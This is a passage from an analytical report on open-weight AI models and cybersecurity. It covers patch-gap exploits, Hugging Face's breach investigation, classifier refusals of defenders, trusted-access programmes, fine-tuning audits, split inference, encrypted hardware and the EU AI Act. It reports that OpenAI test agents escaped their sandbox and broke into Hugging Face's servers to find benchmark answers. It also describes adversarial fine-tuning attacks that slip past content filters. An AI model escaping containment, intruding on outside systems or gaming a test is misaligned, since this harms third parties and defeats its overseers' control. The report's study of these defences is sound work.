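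However, attackers can gain a temporary advantage when a flaw is fixed in an open-source program. Developers often publish the corrected code before most users receive the update, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to test how dangerous this delay is for the Firefox browser. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the model turned published fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious page was enough to let an attacker copy files from the user's computer.

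Skilled people could do this before, but slowly enough that software developers usually had time to distribute the update. Developers can respond by shipping fixes faster or by publishing the corrected code later. Both are harder for a volunteer project than for a browser with a large staff.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals will benefit most from an assistant that can help with many stages of an attack, because most criminal groups are not held up by any single task. A private model would let one person supervise several hacking agents as they break into networks and extend their access. Unlike the groups that Anthropic caught using Claude, this person would leave no records with a provider.

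### Whether the attacks came

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more security incidents and accelerated existing trends, but would not have come close to causing the collapse that some people had predicted. One podcast host had warned in April that such a leak would be "an actual disaster".

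Lambert had a fair point about predictions. Anyone can check the claim that a release will cripple public infrastructure, and by early October that had not happened. A failed power grid or a wave of hospital closures would have been obvious even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. An exploit is also only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack works only if the attacker can set up a malicious page and get people to visit it.

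It is harder to draw conclusions about April from what happened in September, because defenders used Mythos Preview between those dates to find thousands of flaws and had time to repair many of them. If the release of GLM-5.3 did little harm, the delay between the two models may be part of the reason, which would support restricting the strongest models at first.

The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than the lack of visible disaster. When a Chinese state group used Claude to break into companies in 2025, Anthropic could identify the model because it had the conversations. Someone investigating an attack made with a private copy of GLM-5.3 might find the intruder's programs and the stolen accounts, but often nothing that shows which model wrote the programs. Suppose investigators publicly link each attack to its model with probability q, independently of the others.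 The chance that n attacks produce no public link at all is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, the chance that no attack is publicly linked is 60% for ten attacks and 0.6% for a hundred. If q is 1%, the chance is still 37% for a hundred attacks. Nobody knows the real value of q, but it is probably lowest in the first weeks, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and longer to describe it publicly. A month with no publicly linked attacks therefore makes thousands of serious attacks unlikely but doesn't rule out dozens.

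Lambert became less confident during October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, responds to a run of critical flaws disclosed that month, including in the programming platform GitLab. Security staff began calling it "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a difficult period.

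These events do not settle who was right about open weights. As Lambert points out, thieves robbed cryptocurrency exchanges long before GLM-5.3. A rise in disclosed flaws is partly good news, since developers can repair only the flaws they know about, but it also puts pressure on everyone who has to install the repairs before an attacker studies them. An earlier case is closer to what the critics fear. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai had not yet published GLM-5.3's weights, so the attackers must have used something else.

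## Hugging Face's breach investigation: when server safeguards refuse a defender

The dispute over GLM-5.3 was mostly about how attackers might use it. A month before Z.ai launched it, the model's predecessor helped Hugging Face investigate a breach, after closed models had refused much of the same work.

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) says it had weakened the agents' refusals and run them without its usual classifiers to measure their maximum capability.

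### What the investigators asked for

Hugging Face knew none of this when it started investigating. Its AI monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the log of the attackers' activity contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team wanted language models to read the whole log, work out the order of events, list the login details the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

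The team first tried commercial models on their providers' servers. It had to send them large amounts of material from the attack, including commands, exploit code and traces of the system the attackers used to control their programs. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

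Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and within hours finished an analysis that would usually take days. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explained for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, that the log was full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like an intruder's tools. Even with the AI analysis, the team could not tell this code from real intruder tools, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

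GLM-5.2 was useful partly because of a trait that had worried the US government's testers, who found that it never refused to write an exploit as long as nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. This made it helpful to people responding to a breach as well as to intruders.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in this story. But OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies got in touch. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It had guessed that the attackers were using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the model's developer had turned down the safeguards itself. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how well safeguards work on public models.

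Other defenders have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of OpenWorker, a program his own team had published. The team used GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 instead. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people examine their own code. But OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker could download the code and send the same request.

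### Why the server cannot tell who is asking

Suppose someone pastes in a command that copied passwords from a computer, and asks what the command did and why the next step failed. An investigator needs the answer, and so does an intruder whose attack has stalled. If both send the same text, a classifier whose only input is that text can't tell them apart.

The odds that a request comes from an attacker, once the classifier has read it, are

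odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | attacker) / P(text | defender)

The fraction compares how likely an attacker and a defender are to send that text. If both are equally likely to send it, the fraction is 1 and reading the text does not change the odds. Asking users to explain themselves helps only if attackers tell the truth, but the Chinese state group that used Claude in 2025 claimed to be testing its clients' defences.

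Most requests contain some clue to whether the sender is an attacker or a defender, but the two groups' clues overlap. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests out of 100. Attackers' requests average 60 and defenders' average 45, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The service receives 100 requests from attackers and 1,000 from defenders.

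| Threshold: block any score above | Attackers' requests missed, out of 100 | Defenders' requests blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 84 | 23 |
| 60 | 50 | 159 |
| 45 | 16 | 500 |
| 30 | 2 | 841 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 stops another 34 attackers' requests but blocks another 341 from defenders. Better training can improve this tradeoff. If it raised the average score of attackers' requests to 75, a threshold of 60 would miss only 16 of them, though it would still block 159 of the defenders' requests. But training can only use differences that exist in the text, and an investigator's log consists largely of the attacker's own commands.

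A long investigation also takes many requests, and the classifier can block any of them. If a team split 17,000 events into 170 requests and the classifier blocked 5% of the requests, eight or nine would each leave a gap in the timeline.

Anthropic chose a strict threshold for Fable 5, deliberately blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin.

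The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report in June made the problem worse for honest users, because it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 had been back on sale with this classifier for less than two weeks when Hugging Face was attacked, though the older classifiers might well have blocked the logs too.

Anthropic's own tests raise doubts about how much this change improved security. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, so an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A wide margin is easier to justify for work that only the hosted model can do.

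### The case for open weights

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks it is dangerous to depend on closed models during an attack, because the tool may refuse to examine hostile code or the provider may flag the account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He also argues that attackers already use agents without guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender, including those outside the biggest companies, the same abilities.

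Self-hosting the model also protected privacy by keeping Hugging Face's logs in-house. The logs referred to stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked. Sending the logs to a provider would have put them on another company's machines during the break-in.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) argues that this is part of the reason openness makes technology safer in the end. Much of the research on safeguards supports this argument. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering because they had the weights, and nobody outside Anthropic can run those tests on Claude. But weights alone don't reveal everything. *Deep Ignorance* had to train its own models to find out what data filtering does.

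Ng would rather see people use models responsibly than have developers try to make the models safe. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend mostly on the person holding it, but still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. The comparison fits a skilled investigator better than someone who could not write an exploit without the model. Holding people responsible also requires knowing what they did, and a provider has no record of how someone uses a private copy.

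Ng also accuses some closed developers of stoking fear to win regulation that would hold back their competitors. They have that incentive, but the outside tests of GLM-5.3 support part of the concern.

### A model that users lost overnight

Anyone who builds on a hosted model can lose access to it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

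Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the government had acted on verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models for such reasons would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so customers could fall back on them. Still, a company abroad that had planned its security work around Fable 5 lost it for 19 days because of a decision it had no say in.

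The order could not have had this effect on a downloaded model. A government can forbid people to use their copies, and a cloud company can stop renting out computers to run them, but nobody else can switch off a copy on the holder's own hardware. Being unable to switch off those copies would have been a problem if the government had been right about the danger.

### Who controls the rules

A provider can use the same safeguards to block a reply about nerve agents or one about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to align models with human intentions and values work equally well for censors. The effect of these methods depends on who chooses the values. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse by governments and by the companies that train models, but they do not want research on these methods to stop.

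Their clearest evidence comes from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers also filter forbidden subjects out of the training data. Ball and Hackemann give American examples too, including Elon Musk's promise to "fix" answers he disagreed with from the chatbot Grok.

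Server safeguards are the easiest of these controls to change. According to Ball and Hackemann, they need little computing and only modest expertise, whereas retraining a model on different data requires enormous resources. A provider could forbid another subject in an afternoon. Users would see only another refusal and could not read the classifier's rules.

Someone who downloads a model avoids the server's safeguards but still gets whatever the developer put in the weights. Chinese rules, for example, require DeepSeek's models to avoid certain political subjects. The user can remove political refusals as easily as any others, but missing knowledge is harder to restore, and the problem can spread to other developers' models. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has already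 passed through Chinese censorship.

This result is awkward for people trying to build lasting safeguards. Data filtering appeals to them because the holder of an open-weight model cannot easily undo it, which would also make it useful to a censor. If tamper-resistant training ever works well, it could protect political refusals too. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between many models, better auditing, public education and more thought from researchers about how others might use their work. Open weights help with competition and auditing, since users who distrust one developer can switch to another's model, and auditors can examine a model without permission.

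### Trusted access

Closed developers reply that they can serve defenders without publishing weights if they check who is asking. Under trusted access, a provider gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted version of a model. In the formula above, vetting changes the odds before the classifier runs. Suppose vetting admits 990 of the 1,000 defenders' requests in the example and only one of the 100 from attackers. The provider can then raise the threshold to 75, where the classifier blocks about 23 of the defenders' requests. At most one attacker's request gets through.

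Both companies already had such programmes in July, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. Anthropic's programme gave vetted users fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet, but not on Fable. It also required them to let Anthropic retain their data. Hugging Face could have joined before the breach and perhaps used Opus, but it would have had to hand over the logs.

The programmes have since grown. The next table shows the levels described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

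| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, code review, finding flaws | Individuals and organisations |
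| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research on flaws, confirming exploits | Individuals and organisations |

Hugging Face's investigation would now fall under Anthropic's Defense level. To qualify, individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must show their business registration and confirm that they protect their accounts, because vetted accounts are tempting to steal. By default, vetted users may work only on their own systems, and firms need separate approval to serve clients.

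OpenAI acknowledges that its server safeguards can block legitimate defence, and Daybreak Blue removes them from GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing them made almost no difference in OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of the requests and the Blue version completed 2.0%, because the model kept its refusal training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. The test focused on offensive techniques, so Blue may still work well for reading logs.

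Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of a model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's code and suggest repairs. The customer cannot ask it for an exploit. The scanner suits routine repairs better than an investigation, where each question depends on earlier answers.

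The main gap is that a decision takes too long for a company under attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is quick for a background check, but the agents were active against Hugging Face for only about four days. Red Team applications have a target of two weeks and were taking longer because of high demand.

Some legitimate defenders may never qualify for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Under the October version, Anthropic can reject an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in or the risk that somebody could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against access being diverted to others, but a hospital's security team rejected because of its country's legal environment is left with the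 ordinary, heavily restricted model.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. However, models may still refuse approved users' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A government order can also cut off approved users, as happened in June, when approved partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Only some American organisations had it back by the end of the month.

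Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before anything goes wrong. Lee gives the same advice, warning that "an exception process is not a fallback". A company can follow this advice and still apply for trusted access, using the stronger hosted model for everyday work and keeping the open one for emergencies and for logs that must stay on its own systems. Many small organisations, though, don't have the hardware to run such a model.

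## Access without the weights: fine-tuning services, split models and locked hardware

A small organisation that cannot run a model like GLM-5.2 may still want some benefits of open weights, such as adapting a model to its own work or keeping its records on site. It can get some of these while someone else controls the model. A provider can fine-tune and host a custom copy, split a model between its own machines and the customer's, or deliver an encrypted model to chips that run only approved software. The organisation can also rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts one.

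| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop a reply | Who sees the logs | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Training, hosting and checks on each job | On sale, but the checks miss many attacks |
| Split model | Provider and user hold a part each | Provider, by refusing to compute its part | Provider, but only internal states | A network delay for every token | Research on small models |
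| Encrypted model on approved chips | Customer, in a form it cannot read | Whoever controls the approved program | Usually the customer | 1 to 8% of speed if set up well | On sale |
| Computing on encrypted text | Provider | Provider, without knowing what the text says | Nobody can read the text except the user | Minutes for a short prompt | Research |
| Third-party host | Host, and anyone else who downloads the model | Host | Host | A share of the host's chips | On sale |

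### Checking a customer's training data

A hospital might send a fine-tuning service a few thousand discharge letters. The provider would train its model on them and host the result, without giving the hospital the weights. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences for these services, notes that training and hosting the customised model makes the provider wholly responsible for its safety.

The customer's examples can remove the model's refusals, whether or not the customer intends it, just as they can with a downloaded model. But the provider has more ways to respond. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights can use only those that act before it, because the others require control of the fine-tuning.

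The simplest check is to run each training example through a content filter. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) collects eight attacks that get past such filters because no single example looks harmful. Several of the resulting models also responded safely to a standard set of harmful questions, because they gave harmful answers only when their owner asked in a particular way.

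The researchers therefore gave the task to an AI agent. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and design tests based on anything suspicious it found. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran the agent 20 times on each of the eight malicious models and each of five harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught with no false alarms | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
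|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and tailored tests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits using the data and both models, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Tailored tests helped even when the provider allowed no false alarms, but giving the agent every tool helped only if the provider accepted some false alarms. The harmless models received 100 audits in each setting, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Five harmless datasets also cannot represent everything real customers train on.

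Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates in the fourth row, the agent would catch about 56 of them and flag 99 honest ones. Some of those 99 flags would be justified, because harmless training does sometimes weaken refusals, and the agent was good at detecting when it had. Even then, the customer who submitted discharge letters would want an explanation for the rejection.

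Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Opus 4 stopped it from engaging with some of the material. Hugging Face's investigators later had a similar problem.

### Defences during and after training

During training, the provider can add examples of refusals to the customer's data. *Antibody* (2026) instead tries to weaken the effect of harmful examples on the weights. The provider usually can't pick out the harmful examples, and *Surgery* assumes it can't separate them from the harmless ones at all.

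*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains why filtering customers' data or repairing the model after fine-tuning gives incomplete protection. A filter misses examples that are not openly harmful but still shift the model's behaviour. A provider that finds the damage later may not know which examples caused it, or whether the customer will fine-tune the model again. The paper proposes strengthening the model before customers fine-tune it, the same approach that tamper-resistant training takes with open-weight models.

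The provider can also check for attacks each time someone uses the customised model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) distinguishes between having an unmodified model inspect the prompts and replies and having the fine-tuned model inspect its own. The unmodified model seems the safer choice, because it was not trained on the customer's data. These checks could catch an attack that the auditor missed, and the provider could then delete the customised model.

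A developer can also use a fine-tuning service as a trial before releasing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer may not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people would do with the model. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their examples. If they removed the safeguards, the developer could see this and reconsider the release before anyone else had the weights.

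### Splitting the model in two

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the internal states it receives from the one before. In a split model, the user's machine runs some layers and a server runs the rest. *RAC* (2026) describes a layout in which the user's machine runs the first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones.

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Michael Cunningham (2026) built such a system with two small open-weight models. For the 32-layer Mistral 7B, a home graphics card ran the first two and last two layers, and a rented server ran the other 28. For every token, the home machine sent the server about 8 kilobytes of internal states and waited for the result.

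The wait limits the speed. The model needs each token before it can calculate the next, so without further tricks

tokens per second ≤ 1 / round-trip time

When each token needs an 80-millisecond round trip, the model can produce at most 12.5 tokens per second. With delays of 80 to 100 milliseconds, Michael Cunningham puts the practical speed at about 8 to 11 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply takes around a minute. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip helped only a little, because it yielded an average of 1.2 to 1.3 accepted tokens per trip. The network route mattered more than the server's location. Of two rented servers in Texas, one managed only 1.2 tokens per second because its owner routed traffic through Virginia. Compressing the internal states, as *RAC* does, reduces the data sent but still requires a round trip for each token.

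Most of this research aims to hide the user's text from the server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) notes that the server learns about the input only through the internal states. A provider in this position can stop a reply by refusing to run its layers, but it has no text to run an ordinary classifier on.

The hiding is imperfect. In Michael Cunningham's tests, an attacker who saw the internal states recovered about 59% of the tokens when the user's machine ran two layers before sending the states to the server, and 35% when it ran eight. The server in these tests did not know the weights on the user's machine. A developer that had trained the whole model would know them, so it could probably recover more. This could expose a hospital's patient records, but it could also help a provider detect misuse. The provider might also train a probe on the internal states, as Anthropic does for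 Claude, although a user who controls the first layers could alter what the probe receives.

The developer's main worry is that users will reconstruct the hidden layers. Users can see what goes into those layers and what comes out, so they can train a substitute that imitates them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, but that researchers don't know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that is hidden. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that even fully hosted models are partly exposed, by recovering one complete layer of commercial models through ordinary queries. OpenAI had given permission for the attack on its models.

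Hiding more layers makes reconstruction harder but gives the user less of the model. Someone who holds four of Mistral 7B's 32 layers can do hardly any of the research that open weights allow, and cannot run the model when the server is down.

### Encrypted models on approved chips

In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced that Google's customers could run Gemini, its closed model, in their own buildings, even on machines without an internet connection. Google was aiming at organisations that must keep their data on site and previously had to use open models.

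Locked hardware relies on secure enclaves, areas of a chip that other software on the machine cannot read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that the manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt any data that leaves the processor. The customer's computer holds the weights, but its administrators see only encrypted data.

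The developer still has to know that it is sending the model to a real enclave. It can check this through attestation, a chip's signed proof of what code it runs. When the program starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the program the developer approved, the developer can release the key that unlocks the weights. Customers can also use attestation to check a server's code before sending it anything. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Google Cloud uses the technology to protect customers' data.

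Attestation could make a safeguard in the inference code much harder to remove. If the approved program includes a classifier, a customer who deletes it changes the program's fingerprint, so the developer never sends the key. By contrast, anyone could delete Stable Diffusion's filter and still run the model.

But protecting the weights does not let the developer see how people use the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's customers get the audit logs and the tools for enforcing content policies. On a machine with no internet connection, the developer cannot notice a suspicious series of questions or quickly install a new classifier. It has to trust the customer to do both, which is easier with a government department than with an anonymous subscriber.

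The loss of speed from confidential computing can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30 to 40% with some standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

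### When the chip gives way

In 2025, researchers defeated the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack was cheap, but it required physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. SC Media reported that the attack could expose attestation keys, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

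Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that passes the developer's check. The developer would then send the unlocking key to a machine with no protection. Once that person had copied the weights, the developer would be in the same position as one that had published them, but would not have planned for it.

An attack that needs physical access is much less of a concern in a guarded data centre than when the customer keeps the machine on its own premises and employs the people who run its operating system. Google's customers have signed contracts and have a lot to lose, so the risk may be acceptable with them. It would be harder to accept if anyone could buy the same machine.

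*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that current hardware can already protect weights without special chips for governing AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counters that enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable opponents such as states. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside, with no general-purpose software to attack. Both can be right, since an enclave may stop a curious employee but not an intelligence agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that attestation can show what a chip ran, but software alone cannot prevent the owner from using the chip for something else, such as running an open-weight model with no filter.

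A cheaper approach is to make the weights depend on particular hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of lock. A soft lock makes the model slower or less accurate on other chips, and breaking it takes about as much work as fine-tuning. A hard lock scrambles the weights using a measurable property of the approved chip, such as its rounding errors, and the model is useless without that property. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they did not try to stop people with physical access to the approved chip.

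The field is still young enough that *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) described using enclaves to tie licensed weights to one device as a new idea. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help with safety only in niche applications, partly because the specialised chips would be too expensive for many developers.

### Computing on text the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption protects data with mathematics and does not need a trusted chip. It lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

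decrypt(encrypt(a) × encrypt(b)) ≈ a × b

This also works for addition. So a user can encrypt a prompt and send it to a server, which runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns a result that only the user can decrypt.

It is slow because a language model needs operations other than addition and multiplication, which the server has to approximate using polynomials with many terms. The server can also do only a limited number of successive multiplications before it must run a slow step that makes more possible.

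Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that existing systems could in practice handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Researchers have since run much larger ones, but too slowly for most people to tolerate. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds on one H100 to process a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds on eight chips. Writing the reply takes even longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply would take nearly 14 hours.

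Even a fast version would make misuse harder to detect. In these systems, the server holds readable weights, and the encryption hides the user's prompt from it. The server could run a classifier on the encrypted text, but only the user could read the result.

Casper and colleagues describe a reversed arrangement that would suit a cautious developer better. The developer would publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt inputs, so every prompt would have to pass through its service. It could then refuse or record a request before the user's machine ran the model. Nobody has shown that this is practical for a leading model.

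### Renting an open-weight model

A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same powers over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's users. The original developer sees none of the traffic unless it is also the host.

The host's weakness is that its competitors can offer the same model. The operator of the chikungunya platform, for example, responded to Anthropic's blocks by sending biology questions to more permissive services. Suppose each of ten hosts blocks 95% of harmful requests, and their filters make independent mistakes. The chance that at least one host answers a given request is

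1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If one of the ten has no filter, the chance is 100%. A host that tightens its rules protects its own service and perhaps its reputation, but a customer it blocks may need only a few minutes to open an account elsewhere.

The customer can also rent chips and run the model privately. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take about 1,000 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid say a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights fill most of six chips. An eight-chip server has 464 gigabytes left for the users' conversations. Rental prices vary a lot, so the next table assumes two prices per chip.

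| Time on eight chips | At $5 per chip per hour | At $10 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| An evening (5 hours) | $200 | $400 |
| A weekend (48 hours) | $1,920 | $3,840 |
| A month (720 hours) | $28,800 | $57,600 |
| A year | $350,400 | $700,800 |

These costs would deter a teenager who wanted to try an unguarded model, and probably a petty fraudster, who could make do with a smaller one. They would do little to deter an organised criminal group. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, enough to keep the server running for well over a year at either price.

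The expense may burden honest users more than attackers. An attacker might need the model for one weekend, while a hospital needs it every day and has to pay for the chips even when they sit idle at night. A shared host is much cheaper because many customers use the same chips. AISI estimated that a full simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, about the same as renting eight chips for an hour at the lower price.

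Renting chips still leaves a payment record and an account that the cloud company can close. But the enclaves that hide a developer's weights from a customer can also hide a tenant's work from the cloud company. Asad and Grunseid describe the company as able to run the job but not to read or alter it. It would have to learn of misuse some other way, such as from a victim's complaint.

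## The EU AI Act: legal duties for a model that cannot be recalled

Nobody can shut down private copies of a model, so a law on open weights has to work mainly through the developer. The European Union's AI Act gives developers duties that last for a model's whole life, including after its weights are released.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into products. The rules bind the provider, which is whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply. DeepSeek's R1 qualifies for this delay, but gpt-oss does not, because OpenAI released it three days after that date.

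The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

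A package of amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that the package did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the law's introductory text mentions data filtering, refusal training and classifiers as safeguards. In a downloadable image model, classifiers would have the same weakness as Stable Diffusion's filter.

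### What open-source developers are spared

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts open-source developers from the first two duties. Open-source developers based outside the EU also do not need to appoint a representative there.

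To qualify, a developer must offer the model free of charge and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, as the MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 does.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, security or society as a whole. The exemption waives transparency paperwork because open developers already provide much of that transparency by publishing their models, but publishing the weights does not make a dangerous model safer. *Recital 104* adds that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the rules.

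### How the compute threshold works

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. A developer can estimate this from its hardware. OpenAI spent 2.1 million H100 hours training gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that speed:

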